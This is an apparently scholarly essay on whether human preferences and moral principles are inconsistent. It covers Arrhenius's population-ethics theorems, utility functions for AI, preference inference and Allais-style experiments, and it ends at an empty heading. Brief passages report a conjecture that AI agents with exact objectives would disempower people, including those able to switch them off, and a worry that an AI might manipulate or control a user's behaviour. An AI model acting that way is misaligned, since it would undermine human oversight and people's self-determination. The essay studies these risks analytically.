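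Other philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021, 29 authors declared that a satisfactory theory need not avoid it. Some defenders say that people cannot imagine such large numbers, or that they picture a life barely worth living as worse than it is. But the most familiar view that accepts the conclusion, ranking populations by total welfare, has an implication that is harder to accept. On this view, a population of 1,000 people in agony at −100 and 300,000 people at 1 is better than A, because its total welfare is 200,000, twice that of A. A person could avoid this by giving suffering extra weight, but she would then have to reject one of Arrhenius's other four conditions.

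The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels suggest that "better than" is not transitive, in which case all three judgements about A, A+ and B could be true together. The suggestion has some appeal because different things seem to matter in different comparisons. Whether anyone is worse off matters when comparing A+ with A, equality matters when comparing B with A+, and the quality of people's lives matters when comparing A with B. The job-seeker's circle arose in a similar way.

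Temkin acknowledged that without transitivity there might be "no rational basis for choosing between virtually any alternatives". Arrhenius replies that this needs to be shown, but argues that giving up transitivity would not remove the problem anyway. He restates the theorem in terms of what people ought to choose, and finds that every available option can be forbidden. Suppose, for example, that the original thousand people in A+ have 101 instead of 100, so that A+ seems better than A. Each of the three populations is then worse than one of the others. Someone who must choose one of them, but must never choose an option when a better one is available, has no permissible choice.

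### Treating the clash as uncertainty

A person can also conclude that at least one of her principles is false without knowing which. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. She no longer contradicts herself, because she thinks each principle is probably true but does not believe that all of them are. Moberger compares this with a lottery, where it is reasonable to expect each ticket to lose while knowing that one will win.

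She cannot be highly confident in each of the three judgements. Leaving ties aside, every complete ranking of A, A+ and B breaks at least one of them, so the probabilities she gives to each being wrong must add up to at least 1. She can be two-thirds sure of each, but not 90% sure. Eckersley proves more generally that in a circle of $n$ comparisons, at least one must have a probability of $1/n$ or more of being wrong.

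If she is uncertain which theory is right, she still does not know what to do. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* quotes Broome's complaint that this uncertainty "prevents us from working out what we should do", although action on climate change cannot wait. She could weight each theory's verdict by her confidence in it, but she would need a common scale. Suppose she is 90% confident that average welfare matters and 10% confident that total welfare does, and she compares A with a million people at 1. A is better by 99 points on the average view, and the million people are better by 900,000 on the total view. If she treats the points as equivalent, the weighted figures are about 89 for A and 90,000 for the million people, so she would follow the theory she thinks improbable. Neither theory provides a way to convert one kind of point into the other.

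### Eckersley's case against exact utility functions

Eckersley discusses AI systems whose decisions affect who lives, for how long and how well. His examples include autonomous weapons, tools that assess defendants' risk to society, and software that allocates doctors' time. Governments already use single measures for such decisions. Britain's National Health Service, for instance, counts the years of life that a treatment would save, weighted by their quality. Any system that ranks every possible population by a single number must violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions.

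Eckersley argues that learning the numbers from people would not help, because if a supervisor makes all three judgements about A, A+ and B, no utility function can agree with every answer. Developers could decide which principle to violate, but he thinks this would be irresponsible while people are so uncertain and divided about which to give up. He concludes that high-stakes systems should not have utility functions in the strict sense, and proposes two replacements.

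The first is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two pairs in any circle must be unranked, because if only one were, the other comparisons would settle it by transitivity. In the four-condition theorem, the system could leave A unranked against M, Y and Z. Dominance Addition would still hold, since it requires only that M not be worse than A, but Quality would fail. The ranking would therefore neither rule out nor favour replacing a thousand excellent lives with a million that are barely worth living. The system would also need a way to act when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley suggests several, including doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal.

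His other proposal is to give the system a probability that each outcome is better than another. It could then choose the option most likely to be best, if that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This is more flexible, but it can bring the circle back. Suppose the system gives a probability of one third to each of these rankings, from best to worst:

- B, A+, A;
- A+, A, B;
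- A, B, A+.

Each ranking contradicts a different one of the three judgements, so each judgement has a probability of two-thirds. If the system compares the populations two at a time and needs a lead of 30 percentage points to choose, it will choose A+ over A, B over A+, and A over B. This is Condorcet's voting paradox again, with three moral theories in place of three voters. A system that compared all three populations together would find them equally likely to be best and would ask for help.

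Eckersley has a further reason for wanting uncertain objectives. He conjectures that powerful agents with exact, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, because others might get in their way. He also conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives will not do this unless others threaten a wide range of those objectives. He offers no proof of either claim, and the exception could be large, because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly every objective it might have, however unsure it is which one is right.

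The argument gives developers a good reason not to build one answer to a disputed moral question into a powerful system. But that reason comes from uncertainty and disagreement, not from a contradiction between moral principles. If people came to accept the Repugnant Conclusion after reflection, Arrhenius's theorems would not prevent a utility function from representing their values.

### Keeping inconsistent objectives

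Developers could also leave the inconsistency in place and manage it. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, recommend this for measures of fairness, privacy and other aims of responsible AI. They argue that different measures represent different people's values, that several measures capture more of a concept than one does, and that a model trained on several is less likely to exploit the quirks of any one.

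Dai and Xiao's main example is fairness. Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will reoffend, and that 50% of one group and 20% of another do. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 30% of those who reoffend. But a formula that Dai and Xiao cite from Chouldechova implies that it wrongly flags 17.5% of the non-reoffenders in the first group and only 4.4% in the second. No imperfect tool can equalise all three rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. In practice, small differences may be acceptable. Bell and colleagues tested 18 real datasets and found many models that came close to satisfying several fairness measures at once. Dai and Xiao therefore want developers to set a tolerance for each measure instead of discarding all but one.

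This is sensible advice for fairness measures, but they are inconsistent in a weaker sense than Arrhenius's conditions. The measures conflict but do not contradict one another, since they could all agree if the groups reoffended at the same rate or if the tool predicted perfectly. The measures also come in degrees, so a model can nearly satisfy them. It is less clear what it would mean for B to be nearly worse than A, although Eckersley suggests that future work could measure how seriously an action violates a principle.

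Dai and Xiao are also mainly concerned with values that differ between groups of people, and they concede that pluralism does not logically require inconsistency. Training on several objectives does not necessarily keep them separate either. One method they discuss combines the objectives in a weighted sum, as self-driving cars do, which gives the model a single exact objective.

### Considered principles or unrevised intuitions

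Arrhenius says his theorem shows that our considered moral beliefs are mutually inconsistent, so at least one of them must be false. He adds that since a justified moral theory arguably has to be consistent, we seem forced to conclude that no moral theory can be justified.

Moberger thinks the theorems show much less. The conditions are not equally compelling, and people who find one weaker can use the others as premises against it. His example is a stronger version of Weak Quality Addition, which anyone who ranks populations by total welfare already rejects. He also points out that the conditions are meant to hold for every possible population. One of them could be false but nearly true, as Newton's mechanics is, and fail only in odd cases that nobody anticipated. He adds that philosophy has many sets of plausible claims that cannot all be true, for example about free will, and that philosophers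 rarely conclude that all their intuitions are unreliable.

The comparison with Newton is a good reason not to distrust every moral judgement because of one theorem. It helps less with the mere addition paradox, which needs only transitivity and three judgements about three particular populations. Limiting a general principle to ordinary cases will not reconcile those judgements, so a person has to change her mind about at least one of them.

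Many people would not find this difficult, because they never held all the principles. Knutsson denies that population ethics lacks satisfactory answers and attributes the dispute mainly to differences in people's judgements and intuitions. Some people, for instance, do not think that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, and they can reject General Non-Extreme Priority without regret. When people would each reject a different condition, the theorem reveals a disagreement between them, even if it looks like a contradiction in what "we" believe.

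The normative reading requires someone who accepts all the conditions, follows the proof and still keeps them all. Someone who drops a condition after seeing the proof, or becomes less sure of each one, had inconsistent intuitions, but her considered values may be consistent. Arrhenius's proof cannot show how many people would respond in one of these ways rather than keep every condition.

Whether a person who refused would be making a mistake depends partly on what morality is. Moberger reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that inconsistency would be easier to accept if morality were a tool and not a description of an independent realm, since the best tool might be inconsistent. Neither Kagan nor Temkin, who quotes him, is willing to give up moral realism for this reason. The pupil's three totals cannot all be right because there is a correct sum for them to match. If there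 is nothing comparable for values to match, a person's principles could contradict one another without any of them being false, although she still could not follow them all if she had to choose between such populations.

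## Whether choices alone can tell a mistake from a value

Errors, improvised answers, conflicts and contradictions can all produce the same inconsistent choices. Closer observation of the choices alone cannot tell us which of these is the cause, because a choice is an error only if the person would have done better, by her own standards, to choose something else. Anyone who calls it an error has therefore assumed something about what she values. Sometimes we have to assume something about her values even to say that her choices are inconsistent, although on the descriptive reading an experimenter can apparently check whether choices break a rule without taking any view about what is worth wanting.

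### The last apple

The economist Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote his best-known example in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

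In one of Sen's examples, a woman declines the last apple in a bowl but takes an apple when there are two. Standard conditions of consistency forbid this pattern, because a second apple should not make the first one any better. But she was being polite, and taking one of two apples is not rude. In another example, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would learn something about his host from the offer.

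Bossert and Suzumura reply that economists can build the norm into the test by listing the options it rules out on each menu and then asking whether the person chooses the best of the remaining options. If good manners rule out taking the last apple, the guest's only permissible option the first time was to take nothing. A ranking that puts an apple above nothing then fits both of her choices.

This preserves the idea of consistency, but Sen's main point still holds, because the norm has to come from outside the choices. Bossert and Suzumura allow almost any list of forbidden options, though they don't claim that every such norm is desirable. Without further limits, every pattern of choice passes the test, since we can always suppose that the person's norm forbade whatever she did not choose. To find an inconsistency, we need some reason, independent of her choices, to think that a norm is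 or is not hers.

### When two options are the same option

Circular preferences raise a similar problem. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells an example from John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly.

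His preferences look circular, but he can say that there were really four options, which he ranks without a circle. Staying at home without being a coward is best, followed by Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward.

Broome's worry is that the same trick works for anyone. The job-seeker picked B over A, C over B and A over C. She could say that "A when the alternative is C" and "A when the alternative is B" are different options, and rank them like this:

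$$A_{\text{rather than } C} \succ C \succ B \succ A_{\text{rather than } B}.$$

If people may divide options as finely as they like, nobody can ever violate transitivity, and the rule no longer rules anything out.

In *Weighing Goods*, Broome proposes to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice's preferences are consistent if staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is a mountain. Filipović gives the example of Herb, whose preferences should count as inconsistent. Herb is an investor who wants only the highest return but has circular preferences among shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. The return on Fiat shares does not depend on which other shares Herb could have bought, so Fiat is the same option in every comparison and his preferences are still circular.

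Broome's rule is plausible, but applying it requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about. This is awkward for those Broome calls moderate Humeans, who hold that no single preference is irrational but some combinations of preferences are. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that they cannot say which combinations are irrational without first ruling that some differences between options give no reason for preference.

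The philosopher James Dreier replied that we can leave this judgement to Maurice by asking whether he would rather turn down Rome to stay at home than go mountaineering. If he would, he distinguishes between the two ways of staying at home. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that this question won't always reveal the source of circular preferences. Another traveller might have the same preferences because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Mamou thinks instead that decision theory presupposes a description containing everything relevant to the person, and provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate. Filipović abandons finer descriptions and suggests that rationality requires transitivity in some domains but not in others.

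Dreier and Mamou base the rule on what Maurice cares about, which is more modest than basing it on what he ought to care about. But you can't tell even what he cares about from his choices alone. Nobody can offer him a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative is Rome", because in that choice the alternative to staying at home would be mountaineering.

In practice, this weakens the descriptive reading only slightly. The students who reversed their preferences between choosing and pricing faced the same bets both times, and hardly anyone would argue that saving 200 people out of 600 differs importantly from letting 400 die. Treating the options as the same is still a judgement about what matters. The problem is more serious for choices between jobs or holidays, where a person can care about which options she turns down.

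### Six explanations for a bowl of sweets

Suppose that everyone agrees on the options and accepts that a person's behaviour looks inconsistent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could then work out what she wants. As in the mazes of Shah and colleagues, a planner $p$ turns her reward function $R$ into behaviour. This behaviour is described by her policy $\pi$, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. The observer tries to infer $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows perfectly.

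Consider a woman who eats sweets whenever there is a bowl of them on her desk, and an hour later says she wishes she hadn't. At least six pairs of a reward function and a planner fit her behaviour:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Good health | Gives in to temptation, then says honestly what she thinks |
| Sweet tooth | Sweets, and a name for caring about her health | Gets both without making any mistake |
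| Indifference | Nothing | Would behave like this whatever she wanted |
| Doing as she does | 1 point for eating, 1 for voicing regret, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the most points |
| Avoiding what she does | −1 for eating, −1 for voicing regret, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the fewest points |
| Weak will reversed | Bad health | Mistakes everything she wants for its opposite, then acts as in the first row |

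Armstrong and Mindermann call the third, fourth and fifth pairs *degenerate* and write them as $(p_\pi, 0)$, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The planner $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ for every reward function, while the "greedy" planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

The last pair works because two minus signs cancel. For any planner $p$, $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. So if a weak-willed planner with reward $R$ explains her behaviour, the reversed planner with reward $-R$ explains it equally well.

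Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which led Shah and colleagues to add assumptions, is that for any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the first to the second. The one-line proof uses the planner $p_\pi$, which returns the policy $\pi$ whatever the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call this trivial, but it shows why watching a person for longer would not help to tell her mistakes from her values. A planner specifies what she would do under every reward function she might have had, and her behaviour shows only what she does under the one she has.

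The theorem doesn't show whether her values are inconsistent, because it applies equally to a colleague who never touches the sweets and never regrets it. He may want to be healthy and choose accordingly, or he may long for sweets and always choose the opposite of what he wants. The theorem therefore supports neither the descriptive nor the normative reading of the claim that human values are inconsistent. It limits what an observer can learn about anyone's values, even if those values are consistent.

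### What an AI could get wrong

An AI that knew only her behaviour might try to play safe. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how little this could achieve. In this field, the "regret" of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R,$$

where $V$ is the total reward that someone following the policy can expect and $\pi$ is now the AI's policy. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

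$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\, R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Suppose the AI can remove the bowl, leave it half full or fill it. These options are worth 1, 0 and −1 if she wants to be healthy, and −1, 0 and 1 if she wants the opposite. Removing or filling the bowl could turn out to be 2 points worse than the best option, while leaving it half full is certain to be 1 point worse. Every option could fall at least 1 point short of the best one, because whatever an option gains under one reward function it loses under the negative of that function.

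This is a bound on the worst case. It doesn't mean that an AI would do this badly on average, or that the worst case is likely. An AI that could reasonably dismiss the idea that she wants to be ill would remove the bowl.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a danger for AI systems that can influence people. If an AI shows a person advertisements and she buys more sweets, it could conclude either that she wanted them all along or that the advertisements led her to act against her own interests, since both explanations fit what she did. Even an AI that knew what she wanted would have a reason to interfere, because her biases leave her with less of what she wants than she would get if the AI controlled her behaviour. They admit that their formalism does not yet capture ideas like self-determination, which might explain what is wrong with such control.

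### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Most of these explanations seem silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would favour the silly ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Suppose that the shortest program for her policy is a million bits long, and that it takes at most 100 more bits to turn a planner and reward function into a policy, or a policy into one of the degenerate pairs. Any pair that fits her behaviour can generate her policy, so no such pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.

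Even a good psychological theory, which predicts thousands of actions from a few principles, does not by itself separate her mistakes from her values. A degenerate pair can combine the theory's prediction of what she will do with the claim that doing it is all she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the reasonable explanation will usually be longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her and in which situations. For example, arbitrary numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If these details brought the weak-will explanation to 1,001,000 bits, and the observer halved an explanation's probability for every extra bit, each degenerate pair would start out at least $2^{900}$ times as probable.

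This part of the argument is a conjecture and is less secure than the rest. It lacks a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, so its claim that such an explanation is long is unproven. Comparisons of length also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation was a single character. The result about reversed explanations rests on much weaker assumptions. Reversing an explanation means adding two minus signs, which hardly lengthens a program in any ordinary language, so simplicity cannot distinguish someone who wants to be healthy from someone who wants to be ill.

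Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help either. Requiring a simple reward function favours the explanation that she wants nothing, and requiring a simple planner favours the explanations that she picks whichever action scores highest or lowest. Assuming that many people share one planner would rule out the first explanation, because a planner that always produced her behaviour could not also produce her colleague's. But everyone could still share the greedy planner and want to do exactly what they do.

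### What more observation can settle

Researchers who study inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have long known that different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Some of these ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards, are harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a less obvious one. Suppose that a person follows a version of the Boltzmann formula that takes future rewards into account, and that the observer knows how she discounts the future and what effects her actions have. The observer still cannot distinguish her reward function $r$ from

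$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, E[\Phi(s')],$$

where $s$ is her situation, $a$ is her action, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $\gamma$ is her discount factor, and $\Phi$ gives each situation any number at all. What this formula subtracts at one step it adds back at the next, so over time only the value of $\Phi$ at the starting point remains. That value is the same for every plan, and so $r$ and $r'$ recommend the same behaviour.

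An AI that learned $r'$ would serve her perfectly well as long as actions kept having the same effects. In a new environment the extra terms might not cancel, and the AI could choose wrongly. Varied data helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, what is learned from them will carry over to new ones, even without identifying the exact reward function.

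Observing her in a wider variety of environments would not show whether her choices about the sweets are mistakes or reflect her values, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what she would do in every environment. Her learning from experience doesn't help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann allow a situation to include everything that has happened to her so far. The results on variety are more encouraging only because they assume that the observer knows how she turns wants into actions.

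If that assumption is false, the algorithm's output may not reveal it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people do not choose as the model assumes, the inferred reward function is still well defined but may not be theirs. A good fit is not reassuring either, because the Boltzmann model can reproduce almost any pattern of choice if we set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This is much like explaining the behavior of the woman with the sweets by saying that she wants to do whatever she does.

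Distorted beliefs can be just as hard to detect. Biechy and colleagues describe a case where a biased user behaves exactly like an unbiased one, so watching her for longer doesn't change the odds that she is biased. Their test of making an option fail repeatedly can expose confirmation bias, but not every bias. Suppose that a user overlooks half of an option's successes but notices all its failures. She sees forced failures just as an unbiased user would, so the test doesn't reveal her bias. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias, but they prove that in some circumstances a user with this bias has a chance of sticking with a worse option forever. Even a lifetime of steady choices may therefore not show that someone has found the option that suits her best.

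Observers can still use past behaviour to predict future behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an agent might do in new conditions, given what it has done so far. But all six explanations of the sweets make the same predictions. In ordinary science, a false theory usually makes a false prediction sooner or later, whereas an observer who wrongly decides that she has a sweet tooth could go on predicting her behaviour correctly for the rest of her life.

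### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions to learn people's values, and that it cannot get these assumptions from observing behaviour. They compare this with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. They still hope that a few simple assumptions will be enough, and that the rest can be learned from data.

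We can easily exclude some of the explanations if we assume that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want. The woman with the sweets is then unlikely to want to be ill, since she presumably also wears a seat belt, takes her medicine and looks before she crosses the road. The same assumption excludes the idea that she wants to avoid everything she does. But it does not tell us whether she is weak-willed or has a sweet tooth, because on either explanation she gets much of what she wants. The error view and its critics disagree on this question, and answering it requires a more contentious assumption.

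In the formal argument, her saying that she wishes she hadn't eaten the sweets doesn't settle the question, because speaking is one more kind of behaviour, and someone with a sweet tooth might say this to make a good impression. If she wrote the same thing in a private diary, we could suppose that she likes to think well of herself. This is far-fetched, and it seems right to assume that people mostly mean what they say about their own wishes. But she may also say, while eating the sweets, that they are worth it. We would then have to decide which statement to trust, and people's reports about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Experiments in which people review their own choices provide better evidence than a passing remark, but using the later verdict as the standard assumes that it is the better one.

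Other people's judgements are another source. Most observers would say she is weak-willed, and hardly any would say she wants to be ill. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. So if people agree about one another's mistakes, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Developers could try to identify these assumptions and build them into an AI.

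This approach is promising for cases on which people agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence of disagreement. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and people within a single culture disagree about which choices in Allais's gambles are rational. Agreement would not prove the assumptions true, but an AI that made the mistakes everyone makes about one another would still be much safer than one that thought people wanted to be ill.

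Evidence about how people's minds work can tell us things their choices don't, because two people with the same policy can arrive at it in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. The two aims are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. If we could look inside her head and saw that she estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

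That conclusion depends on knowing what the parts of the procedure represent. Patterns of brain activity don't come with labels, as a variable does when a programmer names it "chance of winning", so someone has to work out what each pattern represents. Even then, finding separate processes for craving and planning would not tell us which one reflects the values of the woman with the sweets.

An evolutionary explanation has a similar gap. A bias may have made good use of limited thinking time in the environment where it evolved, and knowing this could help researchers work out how people plan. But Armstrong and Mindermann object that treating the bias as rational for this reason assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they do not.

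### Armstrong's partial preferences

Armstrong's later work openly adopts an assumption about the mind. He identifies a person's basic preferences with comparisons she makes in her own mental models between two situations that differ in one respect, such as "I would rather be rich than poor." He calls these *partial preferences*. His theorem with Mindermann does not apply to them because they are features of how she thinks rather than how she acts. He accepts that counting them as her preferences is a normative assumption that he has chosen and that the facts do not require.

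Most people never make most of the comparisons an AI would need. Armstrong therefore includes those a person would make if asked a brief question that did not put her in an unusual state of mind. The restriction matters because questions can create preferences as well as reveal them, and a long conversation could lead her to almost any preference.

The next step is to combine the partial preferences into one utility function, weighting each by how strongly the person holds it. *Meta-preferences*, or preferences about what to prefer, can raise or lower these weights. Suppose the woman with the sweets gives their taste a weight of 5 and her health a weight of 4. With these weights, the utility function favours eating them. But she also wants to be less ruled by her cravings. If this meta-preference halves the weight of taste to 2.5, health outweighs taste, and eating the sweets counts as a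 mistake.

This method can handle inconsistent preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a simple imaginary agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete, and combines them into a single utility function. Armstrong thinks people's preferences are rarely too opposed to allow a compromise, and that a weighted sum will usually find one. In *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, he considers circular preferences, using the example of someone who thinks Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise round the coast, which would eventually make each city nicer than itself. He expects such cases to be uncommon, but his method still has to deal with them separately.

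The result depends heavily on how the designer sets up the procedure. If the meta-preference had lowered the weight of taste by only a tenth, to 4.5, eating the sweets would have been the right choice. Her meta-preferences can help settle how much influence they should have, but the designer also has to choose a method for combining them. Armstrong hopes that such decisions will not matter much, because every reasonable version of the procedure will avoid disasters. This is plausible, since a strong preference against disasters would count heavily under almost any weighting. The decisions are more likely to matter for the sweets, where a small change in a weight reverses the verdict.

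Armstrong describes himself as constructing a utility function, not discovering one. If he is right, there is no hidden set of true preferences to check the result against. The best remaining test may be to show her the result, including what it implies about the sweets, and see whether she accepts it.

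## Whether people correct their inconsistencies, and whether they ought to

Experimenters have been showing people the inconsistencies in their choices for more than half a century. If someone no longer endorses her choices once she sees they are inconsistent, that supports the view that the inconsistency was an error. If she stands by them, either her values conflict or she has no obligation to follow the rule she broke. Much of this research grew out of the gambles that Allais used to argue against the independence axiom.

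### Allais's gambles, ticket by ticket

The gambles are easier to compare as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice, risky | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| Second choice, safe | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

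Most of Allais's subjects chose the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Weber points out in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* that the second pair of gambles is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from both gambles. Tickets 12 to 100 therefore give no reason to choose one gamble over the other, and tickets 1 to 11 offer the same options in both choices. Someone who obeys independence must choose the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times.

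The statistician Leonard Savage held that rational people obey this rule, but he broke it himself when Allais asked him about such gambles in Paris in 1952. On reflection he reversed one of his answers, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the usual answers were reasonable. Someone who takes the risk in the first choice and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, whereas in the second choice she would probably have won nothing anyway. Like Maurice, who distinguished two ways of staying at home, she can say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a different outcome from merely winning nothing.

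Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, argues that Allais and Savage never found common ground because they disagreed about what an axiom is. Allais treated each axiom as an empirical claim that observation could refute directly, and Savage did not.

### Arguing with people about their choices

Slovic and Tversky tried to settle the dispute by experiment in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people imaginary gambles like Allais's. Those who broke the axiom then read Savage's case for it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern. The test was based on the idea that if a principle is rational, people who understand it better should accept it more, which McKenzie, Sher and colleagues discuss in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025).

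A study of 29 people choosing between imaginary sums is weak evidence, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse reached the same result in 2024 with real payments. Of their 147 subjects, 60 broke the axiom before reading an argument and 61 broke it afterwards.

Many people changed their choices, which the totals don't show. Of the 60 people who had broken the axiom and then read Savage's argument for it, 32 corrected their choices to fit it. Of the 87 who had obeyed the axiom and then read Allais's argument against it, 33 stopped obeying it, 31 of them in the way that Allais defended. Since one short argument could change people's choices in either direction, some of them probably had no settled view of the axiom and formed one from what they had just read. Showing both arguments to everyone would have been a fairer test of what they thought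 on reflection.

### Letting people choose the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about rules for choosing before showing them any gambles. The 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw six of these rules, called axioms, as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for gambles. For each axiom, a subject decided whether to have the computer use it to make a choice for her or to choose for herself. If she accepted transitivity, then picked A over B and B over C, the computer would choose A over C for her without asking. Accepting or rejecting an axiom could affect her payment, so she had a reason to accept only those she wanted to follow.

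About 85% of subjects accepted each axiom. They also saw the reverse of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who picks A over B and B over C should get C rather than A. Only about 10% accepted these reversed rules, so people weren't simply agreeing to everything.

The subjects then made 33 choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken from earlier studies because people tend to break the axioms in them. Subjects broke axioms they had accepted no less often than axioms they had declined (30% versus 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance). Finally, each subject saw every conflict between her choices and an axiom she had accepted. She could change her choices, drop the axiom, do both, or leave things as they were.

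| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Reversed independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subject's own standards. Their evidence is good for transitivity. People usually changed choices that formed a circle, and nobody changed their choices to fit the reversed rule. The evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom that Allais and Savage disagreed about. Hardly anyone could have a good reason to follow reversed independence, yet people changed their choices to fit it 24% of the time, compared with 34% for the real axiom. In another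 experiment, with 500 people online, both figures were 31%. Much of the apparent support for independence may therefore come from a tendency to follow whatever rule people are shown.

The online experiment also included puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, to measure how carefully people reflect. Subjects with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% against 30%). This is only a correlation, but if Savage was right, we would expect the more reflective subjects to favor the axiom at least as often as the others.

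Leaving a conflict in place also doesn't show that someone endorses it. Subjects left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. In another version of the experiment, with more conflicts, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Many subjects probably left conflicts alone because they were tired.

People who change an answer to fit a rule did not necessarily make a mistake the first time. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule were the ones he had found hardest, and that he had switched them all back to follow the rule. He may have had no preference in those cases and used the rule to decide, which is a sensible way to use an axiom.

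Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They found that people changed their choices to fit an axiom more readily than to fit its reversal for only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second axiom requires someone who picks X from X, Y and Z also to pick X from X and Y. They repeated the experiment for this axiom with 451 people online and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller. They suggest that the other axioms are more complex, so people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

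Some of the negative results are weaker evidence than others. One of the six axioms requires anyone who picks X over Y once to do so every time. The original experiment produced only seven conflicts with the reversal of this axiom, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. For the independence axiom, the online experiment produced 471 conflicts with the axiom and 216 with its reversal, and still found no difference.

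### Giving people a reason to refuse

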